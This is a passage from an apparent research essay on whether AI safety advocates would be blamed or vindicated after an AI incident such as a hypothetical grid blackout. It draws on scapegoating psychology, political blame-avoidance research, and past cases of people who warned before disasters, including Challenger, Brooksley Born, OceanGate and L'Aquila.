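These results are mostly reassuring for safety advocates. Oil companies do contribute to climate change, so participants were exaggerating the blame of a party that deserved some. When the researchers asked about the Amish, who plainly had little to do with the problem, participants rated their contribution at only 1.93 out of 6. An advocate with no apparent part in an AI incident would be an equally unconvincing culprit. However, participants never had to choose between a company and its critics, so the studies don't show which people prefer to blame.

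After an AI incident, the people most likely to feel guilty are those who used the system carelessly or let it run unsupervised. The developer would be the obvious party for them to blame. Bowdoin College's *Rothschild* (2017) gives the example of Americans who were outraged by conditions in the Chinese factories that made iPhones but kept buying the phones. In it, Zachary Rothschild, who led the scapegoating studies, says that people look for "a bigger, badder bogeyman" to vindicate themselves. People who use AI every day could be angry at its developers in the same way.

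Someone who had ignored the advocate's warning would have a different reason to feel guilty, and blaming the developer would not fully remove it. An official who never answered her letter would feel better if he could say that her warnings were too vague or too frequent for any sensible person to act on, because then she would be partly responsible for his failure to act. None of the three studies tested this kind of guilt, but it gives people the most direct motive to blame the advocate.

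Mass layoffs could also make people who keep their jobs and profit from AI feel guilty. In *Displacing blame over the ingroup's harming of a disadvantaged group*, Rothschild, Landau and colleagues propose that outrage at an outside group can relieve people's guilt over harm their own group has done. They tested this using the hardships of working-class Americans, with illegal immigrants as the potential scapegoat. After AI layoffs, people might blame familiar targets like these instead of safety advocates.

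Developers often cannot explain why an AI model misbehaved, which might make the control motive especially strong if people react to not knowing the cause, but less so if they react to their own helplessness. The first study did not separate the two, since its questionnaire both described the causes as unknown and reminded people that they could not control the weather. Kofta, Soral and Bilewicz did separate them in *What breeds conspiracy antisemitism?*. In one of their studies, with 370 participants, a lack of personal control increased belief in a Jewish conspiracy, but uncertainty did not.

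If the same is true of AI, a baffling break-in at a distant company might produce little scapegoating because most people's lives would go on as before. Layoffs might produce more, even if everyone understood why they happened, because workers could do little to protect themselves.

### Why a scapegoat needs to look powerful

Guilt and helplessness can explain why people want someone to blame, but not whom they choose. The traditional theory was that frustrated people attack minorities too weak to fight back. *Anti-Semitism in Poland and Ukraine* (Bilewicz and Krzeminski, 2010) describes one objection, that the theory could not predict which minority people would attack.

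In *Sacrificial lambs dressed in wolves' clothing* (2002), the psychologist Peter Glick applied his alternative model to the persecution of Jews. In his model, people in shared trouble turn to an ideology that blames a particular group for it. The group has to seem competent enough to have caused the trouble and cold enough to have wanted it. The Nazis, for example, blamed Germany's collapse on a worldwide Jewish conspiracy and pointed to the success of Jews in banking, the press and government. People would not have found it plausible that a group they considered weak had caused a national collapse.

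Bilewicz and Krzeminski tested the model with national surveys of 1,098 people in Poland and 1,000 in Ukraine in 2002 and 2003. Interviewers asked people whether the economic situation of their family and country had worsened, whether they believed that Jews controlled politics, the economy and the media, and whether Jews should be allowed to buy land and companies. In both countries, people who reported more hardship were more willing to discriminate against Jews. In Poland, they were also more likely to believe in Jewish control, and this belief accounted for part of the link between hardship and discrimination. In Ukraine, people who reported more hardship were not more likely to hold this belief.

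Some researchers think antisemitic beliefs in Russia were not widespread enough before the end of communism for politicians to exploit them. If that was also true of Ukraine, one explanation is that hard times may be able to strengthen an existing story about a powerful enemy but not create one. However, the surveys each measured beliefs at a single point in time, so they cannot show that hardship caused them.

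Success alone does not seem enough to make a group a target. *New psychological model explains why antisemitism emerges* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,765 adults in six countries. Participants who thought Jews were powerful were more likely to feel threatened by them, and those who felt threatened held more antisemitic attitudes. People who favoured social hierarchies saw a threat to their own group's position, while people who opposed hierarchies saw a threat to equality. Many people also stereotype Asian people as successful, but participants thought they were less powerful and less malicious than Jews, and the model explained much less of the prejudice against them. This survey, too, was taken at a single point in time.

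Safety advocates have several of the features that, in Glick's model, make accusations against a group convincing. They are a small and technically skilled group, and some of them run or work for the companies whose products frighten people. Much of their funding has come from effective altruism, a movement that many people know little about and that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good. Friends in government give advocates more influence, but also make it easier to portray them as secretly controlling public policy. The comparison with Jews applies only to what makes an accusation convincing. Advocates are not an ethnic minority, and they chose their cause. The idea that Jews secretly run the world is a fantasy, whereas some claims about advocates' influence may be true.

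AI safety advocates fit the rest of the model less well. They openly say that they want to prevent harm, so an accuser has to persuade people that this hides another motive, such as controlling the technology or shutting out competitors. Most people also have no long-standing stereotype of them. If the difference between Poland and Ukraine is a guide, layoffs or a frightening incident would hurt advocates more if people had already heard years of stories about their secret influence. The 2026 survey also suggests that these stories could appeal to both left and right. Some people might resent wealthy donors with too much say over public policy, and others might resent experts who want to take away their freedom or their country's lead in AI.

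### Punishing someone known to be innocent

All these theories assume that people at least partly believe the scapegoat did something. *Shifting Punishment onto Minorities* (Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people would punish someone they knew had done nothing. The study took place in eastern Slovakia, where the Roma are a poor minority who face widespread prejudice. The participants were 337 students from the Slovak majority and 484 young Roma adults.

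Each participant made decisions about three strangers who had each earned 8 euros by working. One, the wrongdoer, could destroy some or all of the earnings of another, the victim, but gained nothing from it. The third was an uninvolved bystander. The participant could not punish the wrongdoer, but could reduce the bystander's earnings at a cost of 10 cents per euro. Participants decided what to do for each amount the wrongdoer might destroy, from nothing to all 8 euros. The victim always came from the participant's own ethnic group, and photographs showed whether the wrongdoer and the bystander were Slovak or Roma.

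Among the Slovak students, 23% punished the bystander. When the wrongdoer had destroyed nothing, the students took almost nothing from the bystander and treated Slovak and Roma bystanders alike. For each extra euro of damage, they took an average of 0.08 euros more from a Slovak bystander and 0.16 euros more from a Roma one. They took more from Roma bystanders even when the wrongdoer was Slovak, so collective blame of the Roma for what one of them had done cannot fully explain the difference. The Roma participants also punished bystanders, but Bauer and colleagues found no evidence that they treated Slovak bystanders worse than Roma ones.

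The sums were small, and most of the Slovak students did not punish the bystander. In a separate task where participants could punish the wrongdoer directly, the Slovak students responded to the harm about five times as strongly. Punishing bystanders seems to be a weak substitute for punishing the person responsible. The experiment could not show whether the students were reacting to ethnicity, culture or poverty, and the pattern might not appear outside eastern Slovakia.

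These results appear to conflict with Glick's model, because the Roma are a weak group, but the two may apply to different situations. In the Slovak experiment, everyone knew who had caused the harm, so the bystander served only as a safe outlet for anger. When people are looking for an explanation, the scapegoat has to seem capable of causing the harm. Glick's title suggests that a scapegoat can be weak but seem dangerous, like a lamb mistaken for a wolf. Safety advocates could be in that position, because they have far less money and power than the largest developers, but accusers can make them sound influential.

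### Four conditions

Taken together, these theories predict that people are most likely to blame an advocate under four conditions, none of which researchers have tested on AI safety advocates:

- People suspect that she wanted the harm or stands to gain from it. The messenger experiments give this the most direct support, though they measured dislike and not blame.
- People believe that she has hidden power. This makes it easier to believe that she could have caused a large disaster, but the evidence comes mainly from surveys about a very different group.
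- Someone offers a plausible story about how she caused the harm. The Slovak students punished bystanders without one, but only a minority did so, and on the path model a public accuser needs one.
- The audience feels guilty, powerless or angry, and cannot easily punish whoever is responsible. Layoffs are likely to meet this condition more often than a break-in at a distant company.

The advocate in the blackout example meets few of these conditions. She works alone, she sent her results to the developer, and people can be angry at the developer and the grid operator. Suppose instead that she had advised the regulator, a billionaire had paid for her research, her campaign had delayed an update to the agent's software, and the developer had since gone bankrupt. An accuser could then say that she had blocked the repair, that she had powerful backers, and that the blackout had helped her cause.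 If the update would not have prevented the blackout, she would be no more responsible than before, but many more people might blame her.

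## What do politicians gain by choosing one culprit over another?

Elected leaders have a strong motive to make accusations like this, because voters may otherwise blame them. Since the 1980s, political scientists have studied how officials try to escape blame. Their research suggests that leaders consider which stories the public will believe and how much each story would damage them. That damage may have little to do with who caused the harm.

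### Why officials fear blame more than they want credit

*The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (Weaver, 1986) argued that politicians mainly want to avoid blame for unpopular actions rather than claim credit for popular ones, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains (negativity bias). In elections for US state governors, for example, rising unemployment markedly reduces the incumbent's expected vote, while falling unemployment helps only a little, if at all. *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap* (Weaver, 2013) added that people also pay more attention to negative information, which makes attacking opponents attractive.

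In the blackout example, a regulator approved the AI agent. If the agent had worked, each household might have saved a few dollars a month and hardly noticed. When it failed, two million people wanted to know who had let it run the grid. Fear of blame should make regulators cautious, as safety advocates want, but refusing approval would also have brought blame. The developer and the grid operator would have complained at once about lost savings, and nobody would have seen the blackout that the refusal prevented. Officials may also expect to shift the blame if something goes wrong, and the easier that is, the less reason they have to prevent the harm.

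Weaver's list of blame-avoidance strategies includes these four:

- Agenda limitation: keeping an awkward choice from coming up at all, for example by never holding a hearing on AI agents in power grids.
- Passing the buck: making someone else take the decision, such as a court or a state government.
- Jumping on the bandwagon: switching to the popular side once it is clear which side that is.
- Scapegoating: for example, blaming one junior engineer for the whole blackout.

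Politicians who join the popular side after an incident can help an advocate. A minister who ignored her for years may adopt her proposal within a week, because opposing it has become politically dangerous.

In *The Blame Game*, Hood sorts methods of avoiding blame into three groups. Presentational strategies change how people see the event. An official can argue their case, apologise and declare the matter closed, change the subject or keep quiet. Agency strategies change who is formally responsible, usually by delegating a risky task to another body. Policy strategies change what the organisation does, for example by following fixed procedures so that nobody has to defend a personal judgement, or by giving up an activity that could go wrong.

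Delegation matters most for safety advocates who gain influence. A government might ask an independent evaluator to certify AI models before their release. If a certified model then caused harm, the minister could point to the certificate. On the path model of blame, the evaluator would also deserve some blame, because it had taken on a duty to find the danger. Politicians seem to hold delegates responsible more readily for failure than for success. Nielsen and Moynihan found that showing elected officials performance data made them more willing to hold public managers responsible, but only when the results were poor, according to The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants*.

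Some of this blaming is useful. Hood argues that it can help establish who was responsible for what. A minister and an evaluator who accuse each other may reveal facts that both would rather hide.

### Causal stories and framing contests

To shift blame, a leader needs an account of what caused the harm. Stone calls such accounts causal stories in *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (2022, first published in 1989), and distinguishes four kinds by whether someone was guiding the action and whether anyone intended the result. *Developing Causal Stories*, a textbook chapter from Maricopa Community Colleges, gives hurricanes as an example of an accidental cause, and companies that chose to increase profits rather than control pollution as an example of an intentional one. People could tell all four kinds of story about the blackout.

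| Causal story | Was someone guiding the action? | Did anyone intend the result? | Version for the blackout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental | No | No | Freak weather created a situation that no test could have covered |
| Intentional | Yes | Yes | A foreign government took over the agent and cut the power |
| Inadvertent | Yes | No | The developer sold the agent without testing it on a large grid |
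| Mechanical | No | Yes | The operator had set the agent to sacrifice households to protect equipment, and it did |

The developer would prefer the accidental story, in which nobody is to blame. A machine that runs amok counts as an accident in Stone's scheme, so even a story about an AI with a will of its own could help the developer. The safety advocate would tell the inadvertent story about the developer. Someone who wanted to blame the advocate could also tell an inadvertent story, in which her campaign delayed a repair, or an intentional one, in which she wanted the technology to fail.

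Usually several such stories compete. In *Crisis exploitation*, Boin, 'T Hart and McConnell call this a framing contest. Officials and their critics try to escape blame, strengthen their political position and promote the policies they already favoured. Some say the event was an unfortunate incident with no wider lesson. Others call it a serious threat to a basically sound system that needs defending. A third group says it exposed what was wrong with the system and is a chance to change it.

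After an AI incident, safety advocates would normally take the third position. Developers could take the first, or the second if they could point to an outside enemy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect developers to call for building defensive AI faster, which is an example of the second position.

Boin and colleagues compared fifteen framing contests and looked separately at what happened to leaders and to policies. Leaders tended to fare better when people placed the cause outside the government, when they had not been in office long, and when experts rather than politicians ran the main inquiry. A long-serving leader has more trouble explaining why he didn't address the problem earlier. These patterns are only suggestive, because fifteen varied cases can't establish how much each factor matters. A leader can also survive a crisis that changes policy. For example, a president could stay in office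 after an AI incident by accepting the rules his critics wanted.

### How voters divided the blame for Katrina and COVID-19

Voters won't believe every story a leader tells about who is to blame. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005, national, state and local officials blamed one another for the slow response. START's *Assigning Blame*, a page by a consortium of terrorism researchers, describes a survey experiment that Neil Malhotra and Alexander Kuo designed to test whom the public blamed. The survey, conducted in May 2006, had a nationally representative sample of 397 American adults.

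Respondents ranked seven public officials by how much blame each deserved for the deaths and property damage in New Orleans. Some respondents saw the officials' party affiliations, some saw their job titles, and others saw both. Party labels made respondents blame officials of the opposing party more. Job titles led respondents to make more principled judgements, based on each official's responsibilities.

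Malhotra (2008), in *Partisan Polarization and Blame Attribution in a Federal System*, found that supporters of both parties changed their judgements in the same direction when given the job titles, even though Republicans and Democrats disagree in general about what the federal government and the states should each do.

This is moderately good news for safety advocates. Most people would not know who had the power to stop a dangerous AI system, and information about people's jobs would show that an outside advocate had no such power. That information would help an advocate who sits on a government panel less. Party labels would hurt any advocate whom the public associates with one side through donors, former colleagues in government or endorsements. The Katrina survey also forced people to rank the officials, so moving one up meant moving another down. Carro and Lagnado's participants could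 give everyone a high score, and they often blamed several parties heavily. So even if a leader persuades voters to blame someone else, they may still blame him too.

*Shifting the Blame* (Maestas, Atkeson and colleagues, 2008) found that federal politicians had some success in presenting the poor response to Hurricane Katrina as the state's failure, although the size of the effect depended on what people were already inclined to think. People who followed the coverage more closely were more likely to accept that the state had failed. Yet President George W. Bush still received most of the blame, and he made things worse for himself by suggesting that nobody could have foreseen the levees breaking and by pointing to failures by state and city officials.

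Accepting blame might have served him better. *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?* (Miller and Reeves, 2022) found in survey experiments that elected executives who claimed the blame during a crisis kept more public support than those who deflected it, mainly because people thought better of their leadership. If negativity bias makes politicians avoid blame even when accepting it would help them, some scapegoating is a mistake. But a survey experiment cannot include everything that follows an admission, such as lawsuits or months of attacks by opponents who quote it.

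Graham and Singh's *An Outbreak of Selective Attribution* studied partisan blame in the United States during the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. Democrats' and Republicans' perceptions of the situation changed in parallel, but their views on who was responsible diverged. As the situation worsened, both groups blamed President Trump more, but Democrats' blame rose faster, by 0.044 a week on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.016 for Republicans.

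People might therefore agree on what happened in an AI incident and still disagree about who was at fault. For example, even if investigators convinced nearly everyone that an AI agent had cut the power, supporters of each party could still blame different people for letting it happen.

### Why prevention earns little credit

Safety advocates ask officials to spend money or restrict an industry to prevent something that voters may never see. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) tested whether voters reward that kind of decision. The study combined results from the five US presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with data on federal disaster spending and disaster damage in more than 3,000 counties. It controlled for each county's usual political leanings and for national swings to measure whether a county's vote changed when its disaster spending did.

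Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending after disasters. Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person gained the party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. Nationally, one extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Only direct payments to individuals, such as compensation to farmers for ruined crops, won votes. Relief spent on shared needs, such as clearing debris, did not, and neither did spending on preparedness, such as flood defences and emergency planning.

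Preparedness was nevertheless a very good investment. Healy and Malhotra estimated that spending 1% more on it over two four-year election cycles, about $6.7 million, reduced disaster damage in the following cycle by 0.105%, or $49.4 million. That is a little over $7 of avoided damage per dollar in a single cycle, and about $15 when benefits in later years are included, with allowances for interest and wear. These are averages, and further spending would probably bring smaller returns because governments tend to do the most urgent projects first. Despite the high average return, the federal government spent only $195 million a year on preparedness from 1985 to 2004, compared with $3.05 billion a year on relief.

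Why voters were indifferent is less clear. They ignored even projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so uncertainty about which president deserved the credit does not seem to explain it. They also ignored the largest projects. But Healy and Malhotra had no measure of media coverage, so they could not tell whether voters placed little value on preparedness or had never heard about the projects.

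Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, argue that voters do value disaster prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% wanted the government to prioritise prevention over relief and 20% wanted the reverse. Strong majorities of Republicans, Trump voters and people with little trust in government also chose prevention. Respondents then judged a hypothetical governor who either raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster spending, or refused to. Spending more on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. A follow-up survey in 2023, when COVID-19 was less prominent, again found strong support for prioritising prevention.

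People can support prevention in a survey without voting for it, so Gilens and colleagues looked at state ballot measures devoted to preventing natural disasters. Between 1990 and 2022, legislatures put eleven of these on general-election ballots, and voters approved 82% of them. Over a similar period, voters approved 75% of all the measures, on any subject, that legislatures put on those ballots. Eleven is a small number, and some of the votes followed a disaster, but the results suggest that people are also willing to vote for prevention.

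Both findings can be true, because respondents were told exactly what the hypothetical governor had spent, while real voters seldom hear about a flood wall that worked. Gilens and colleagues offer this explanation and also cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. That belief would give legislators little reason to publicise what they had prevented.

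People who work to prevent disasters therefore have trouble proving that their work succeeds. If a safety rule stops an AI agent from blacking out a region, nobody experiences the blackout, but the developer can show exactly what the rule cost. An incident makes the danger visible and can quickly vindicate the people who warned about it. In January 2005, California's water department published a warning about flooding in the Central Valley, a situation experts described as a "ticking time bomb". Large-scale action came only after Katrina, a disaster in another state, drew attention to the levees. In 2006, 64% of California's voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control, including many voters in places the work would not directly protect.

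Public interest in preventing another disaster may not last. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their top concern. The two surveys used different questions, which exaggerates the drop, but it still looks large. Safety advocates who want a law passed after an incident would benefit from having a specific proposal ready, as California's flood engineers did. A proposal to repair particular levees is also easier to put on a ballot than a general call for caution about AI.

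A leader who does not want to admit that the advocates were right can instead compensate households and businesses for the blackout, but that has limits too. After Katrina, the federal government delivered more than $94.8 billion to the Gulf Coast, and the president's party still suffered heavy losses in 2006 and 2008. The war in Iraq and many other things also influenced those elections, but Healy and Malhotra suggest that early coverage of the mishandled rescue had already shaped voters' opinion of the administration.

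### A worked example: choosing a culprit for the blackout

Suppose the blackout happens under a president who has promised that AI will make the country richer. The developer's chief executive is his friend and a donor to his party. The president took office a year ago, and his regulator approved the agent under rules his predecessor wrote. There is no evidence of a foreign attack. As in the last version of the example, the safety advocate's campaign had delayed a software update that would not have prevented the blackout.

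The president can blame the developer, a foreign rival, his predecessor's rules or the safety advocates. The numbers in this table are invented. They show the political damage to him, from 0 (none) to 10 (very high), and he wants the lowest total.

| Culprit | Risk that voters reject the story | Harm to his allies and plans | Attention to his own record | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 1 | 8 | 4 | 13 |
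| Foreign rival | 7 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Predecessor's rules | 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Safety advocates | 7 | 1 | 3 | 11 |

Voters would readily believe that a careless developer was at fault, but saying so would hurt a donor and the president's plans for growth. Blaming a foreign attack would give him a reason to build AI faster, but only until investigators reported no sign of one. Blaming the advocates is also risky, because few voters have heard of them, they had no authority over the grid, and the accusation would lead journalists to the test results that the developer ignored. Blaming his predecessor's rules would hurt the president least, though people might ask why he kept them for a year.

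Now suppose the developer's chief executive funds the opposing party and everything else stays the same. The harm to the president's allies and plans from blaming the developer falls from 8 to 1, and the total falls from 13 to 6. That is the lowest total of any culprit, so the president does best to blame the developer. The advocate's ignored test results now help him, and he may praise her in a speech. She gains credit because of whom the chief executive supports, even though the blackout and her warning are the same as before.

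If the developer's chief executive is still the president's friend but the advocate advised the previous president and helped write his rules, voters would more readily believe that she had influence. The risk that they reject the story might fall from 7 to 3. Blaming the advocates would then do the president 7 points of political harm, one point less than blaming the rules alone. He could also blame both by saying that his predecessor let alarmists write bad rules. An advocate cannot choose the developer's friends, but she can make this story harder to tell by working with both parties.

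The calculation also changes if the president is instead the opposition's leading candidate when the blackout happens. The rules belong to the government he is trying to replace, and he has no record of his own to defend. The political penalty for blaming the rules falls from 8 to 4, and attacking the advocates would only distract voters from the government's failure.

Finally, the president could take the blame himself. Suppose he expects to lose 9 points by doing so: 0 from disbelief, 2 from harm to his plans and 7 from attention to his record. He would then rather blame his predecessor. But if voters respected him for accepting responsibility, as Miller and Reeves' participants did, he might lose only 5 points from attention to his record. Accepting the blame would then lose him 7 points in total and be his best choice, but he might not choose it because he had overestimated how badly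 voters would react.

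## What happened to those who warned before earlier disasters?

Few studies of voters and leaders tracked what happened to the people who had given warnings, so the best evidence on that comes from past disasters. This section compares those cases on four points: what someone said beforehand, who was blamed, what happened to the person who gave the warning, and whether policy changed.

### Employees and officials who turned out to be right

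The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in a booster rocket, where cold weather had stiffened the rubber seals, called O-rings. Six months earlier, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the boosters, Morton Thiokol, had warned its vice president of engineering that the seals could fail disastrously (Boisjoly 1985, *Memo from R. M. Boisjoly to R. K. Lund*).

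The night before the launch, Boisjoly and his colleagues persuaded Thiokol to recommend waiting for warmer weather. According to The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger*, NASA managers objected that the engineers could not prove the seals would fail. The evidence was mixed, because gas had also leaked past a seal on a launch at 75°F (24°C), though the damage in cold weather was much worse. Thiokol's executives overruled the engineers. The company faced a $10 million penalty if its boosters delayed the launch, and its $800 million contract was up for renewal.

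The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident blamed the faulty joint and the managers at NASA and Thiokol who had come to treat it as an acceptable risk. It also found that the officials who made the final decision to launch had not known about the engineers' objections.

Boisjoly gave the commission his memos, and his position at Thiokol got worse. In the Online Ethics Center's *Post-Disaster Treatment*, he describes how managers kept him away from NASA and the main redesign work while telling him he was important to it. A division president rebuked him for making the company's problems public, and some colleagues thought his testimony was hurting them all. He went on sick leave in July 1986 and never returned. Two years later, the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him an award, according to the Online Ethics Center. In *Challenger's Whistle-Blower*,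 Pennisi calls him both a national hero and a professional pariah.

Thiokol also demoted Allan McDonald, the engineers' supervisor, who had interrupted a closed hearing to correct a NASA official. Members of Congress then threatened to end the company's work for NASA if it punished the engineers, and Thiokol backed down. The Public's Radio credits McDonald with leading the successful redesign of the joints, while Boisjoly thought McDonald had only got his old job back. Either way, McDonald's position improved after politicians with power over Thiokol's main customer took his side.

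NASA changed its launch procedures so that contractors' objections would reach the launch team. But when the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, investigators again found that barriers within NASA had kept safety information from the people who needed it.

Brooksley Born had far more authority than Boisjoly. She chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a US financial regulator, from 1996 to 1999. She worried about over-the-counter derivatives, which are privately traded contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower defaults. In early 1998 she planned to ask for public comment on whether this market needed more regulation. Her opponents blamed her for a financial crisis before one had happened. According to Public Citizen's *Unregulated Derivatives Trading*, the Treasury official Lawrence Summers reportedly called to say that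 he had 13 bankers in his office who thought she would cause the worst financial crisis since the Second World War.

Born went ahead in May, and other regulators, including the Federal Reserve's chairman, Alan Greenspan, asked Congress to stop her. That September, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly defaulted. It had less than $5 billion in capital but held derivatives with a face value of $1.25 trillion, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York organised a rescue. In testimony published by the CFTC (1998), Born called the episode a "wakeup call". Despite this clear warning, Congress blocked her from regulating the market a few weeks later and deregulated it in December 2000. Born (2011), in *Deregulation*, notes that the market then grew more than sevenfold by June 2008.

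The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that the 2008 financial crisis had been avoidable. It blamed reckless financial firms and regulators who had the power to act but did not use it, and it named Greenspan as a champion of deregulation. It also found that derivatives had contributed significantly to the crisis. Born was a member of the commission and voted for its report, so this finding is not an independent verdict on her warning. Hennessey (2011), in *Dissenting Statement*, complained that people kept offering the commission a single cause for the crisis, and gave unregulated derivatives as one example.

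Born still achieved all three degrees of vindication, but only ten years or more after her warning. Newspapers praised her in October 2008, and *A New Media Hero Is Born Just a Few Years Too Late* (Harper's, 2008) pointed out that the praise was rather late. In 2009 she received a Profile in Courage Award (*Federal Officials who Championed Fiscal Responsibility Honored*, John F. Kennedy Presidential Library, 2009). Her seat on the commission gave her influence, and in 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act brought much of the derivatives market under regulation.

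OceanGate fired David Lochridge, its director of marine operations, for warning about Titan, the submersible it had built to take paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) details his case but identifies him only by his job title. On 18 January 2018, he gave managers an inspection report listing 26 components that needed repair or further attention, and he advised against using the vessel until they had dealt with them. He argued for more hull testing at a two-hour meeting the next day, and OceanGate fired him four days later.

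Lochridge complained to the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) that OceanGate had retaliated against him. The company then sued him, claiming he had given OSHA confidential information. An OSHA investigator emailed the Coast Guard about the case, but the email never reached the intended recipient. OSHA had a backlog and never began its investigation. In December 2018 Lochridge withdrew the complaint, citing the emotional toll of the legal battle and the lack of progress.

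Titan imploded on 18 June 2023, killing OceanGate's chief executive, Stockton Rush, and four others. The Coast Guard's investigators held OceanGate mainly responsible. If Rush had survived, they would have recommended referring him to the Justice Department for a possible criminal investigation. Among the causes, they also listed the company's practice of firing senior staff, which discouraged others from raising safety concerns. Lochridge's dismissal became part of the case against the company. At a public hearing, he testified that it had been "inevitable something was going to happen", as New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported.

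Lochridge was right about OceanGate, but he had not inspected the hull that killed five people. The hull he inspected cracked in 2019, and OceanGate replaced it. His broader complaint, that the company was putting people in a hull it had not properly tested, applied to both hulls. An AI safety advocate could face the same difficulty if she tests one model and a later version causes harm.

Policy has changed less since Titan than it did after Challenger or the financial crisis. OSHA now sends complaints like Lochridge's to a Coast Guard inbox that staff monitor full-time. The investigators also recommended requiring submersibles that carry anyone besides the owner to meet recognised construction standards, but the recommendation is not binding.

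### A scientist who lost his job after the flood

Ivor van Heerden's troubles came mostly after the disaster. He was deputy director of Louisiana State University's hurricane centre and had helped develop computer models of storm surges. The Lens' *Too late to save face but time for LSU to settle* (2013) reports that those models proved accurate when Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in 2005. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which had built the city's flood defences, said the storm had been too big for them. Within weeks, van Heerden had evidence that many of the defences had failed because of poor design and construction.

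The Corps admitted design failures in 2006, and the federal government later spent about $14 billion on new flood defences for the area. The university still took away van Heerden's title and told him his job would end in May 2010, as The Times-Picayune's *Ivor van Heerden, who pointed fingers in Hurricane Katrina levee failures* reported. He sued, alleging that officials had feared losing federal grants because of his criticism of the Corps. The university would not discuss the lawsuit, but Claims Journal (2010) quoted the chancellor as saying that the university supported its faculty and their research.

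In October 2011 a judge rejected the university's argument that van Heerden had criticised the Corps as a university employee, so his free speech claim could continue. The judge dismissed several other claims, including conspiracy, according to Claims Journal's *Employment Didn’t Muzzle Fired Scientist in Hurricane Katrina Case* (2011). The university settled a week before the trial, on terms neither side would discuss, The Lens' *Ivor van Heerden, LSU settle wrongful termination lawsuit* (2013) reported. As a result, no court decided why he had lost his job. The American Association of University Professors, however, took his side and censured the university, according to FIRE's *AAUP Censures Louisiana State for Firing Professor Who Spoke Out*.

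If van Heerden was right about the university's motive, it punished him for saying who had caused the flood, not for predicting one. Boisjoly was also treated worst after he helped investigators. Each man's employer depended on the money or goodwill of an organisation that the evidence embarrassed. Evaluators that rely on AI developers for funding or access to models could face similar pressure after an incident.

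### Convicted for reassuring the public

Italy prosecuted experts who had not warned people enough before an earthquake killed 309 people in and around the city of L'Aquila on 6 April 2009. Small tremors had frightened residents for months, and Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician, had been predicting a bigger earthquake from radon gas measurements. Seismologists doubted his method, and an earthquake he had expected in the nearby town of Sulmona had not happened.

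On 31 March the national Civil Protection Department brought a group of experts to L'Aquila to assess the risk. The department's deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, told a television interviewer that the tremors posed "no danger". When the interviewer suggested that everyone could relax with a glass of wine, he agreed. Many local families customarily left the house after a tremor. Relatives of the dead later testified that the official reassurance had persuaded people to stay indoors.

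In October 2012 Judge Marco Billi convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. ScienceAlert explains that he found they had failed in their legal duty by analysing the risk superficially. According to Physics World, he also blamed them for uncritically taking part in a "media operation" ordered by the head of the department, Guido Bertolaso. Scientists around the world protested that nobody can predict earthquakes, though Billi had not convicted the seven of failing to predict one.

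Lawyers for the six experts argued on appeal that nobody had proved a clear causal link, as Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* reported. In November 2014 the appeal judges acquitted all six and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Survivors in the courtroom shouted "shame", according to The Independent's *Italian scientists win appeal against manslaughter charge*. INGV's *Verdict of the Supreme Court* records that Italy's highest court confirmed the acquittals on 20 November 2015. The court also upheld De Bernardinis's conviction, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L’Aquila earthquake case* (2015). A wiretap had implicated Bertolaso, according to Eos, but he was acquitted in a separate trial in 2016.

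In the end, the only person with a conviction was the official who had publicly told people they were safe. An evaluator or minister who declares an AI model safe takes a similar risk, though a criminal conviction would be much less likely in countries that rarely prosecute this kind of negligence. An evaluator who reports that its tests were inconclusive faces less risk, and an advocate who warned of the danger has even less to fear from a case like this one.

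Many residents felt the earthquake had proved Giuliani right, although seismologists still do not accept radon as a way to predict earthquakes and he had been wrong about Sulmona. People can get credit after a disaster even if their warning had no sound basis. Similarly, some people whom an AI incident appears to vindicate may only have been lucky.

### Accused of causing the disaster

In three other cases, critics blamed the disaster on people who had warned of the danger, prepared for it or offered a remedy.

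On 18 October 2019, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation held an exercise in New York called Event 201. Business leaders and officials discussed how they would respond to an imaginary coronavirus that killed 65 million people in 18 months. News of a real coronavirus in Wuhan came about ten weeks later. By late January 2020, social media users were claiming that the organisers had predicted or even planned the pandemic. In a 2021 book, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who became US health secretary in 2025, presented the exercise as one of several rehearsals for authoritarian control.

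The accusers had little evidence beyond the timing of Event 201 and its resemblance to the pandemic. Coronaviruses had already caused deadly outbreaks of SARS in 2003 and MERS in 2012, so a coronavirus was an obvious choice for an exercise. US intelligence agencies concluded in 2021 that the COVID-19 virus was not a biological weapon and that Chinese officials had not known about it before the outbreak. No official inquiry has found that Event 201 played any part in the outbreak.

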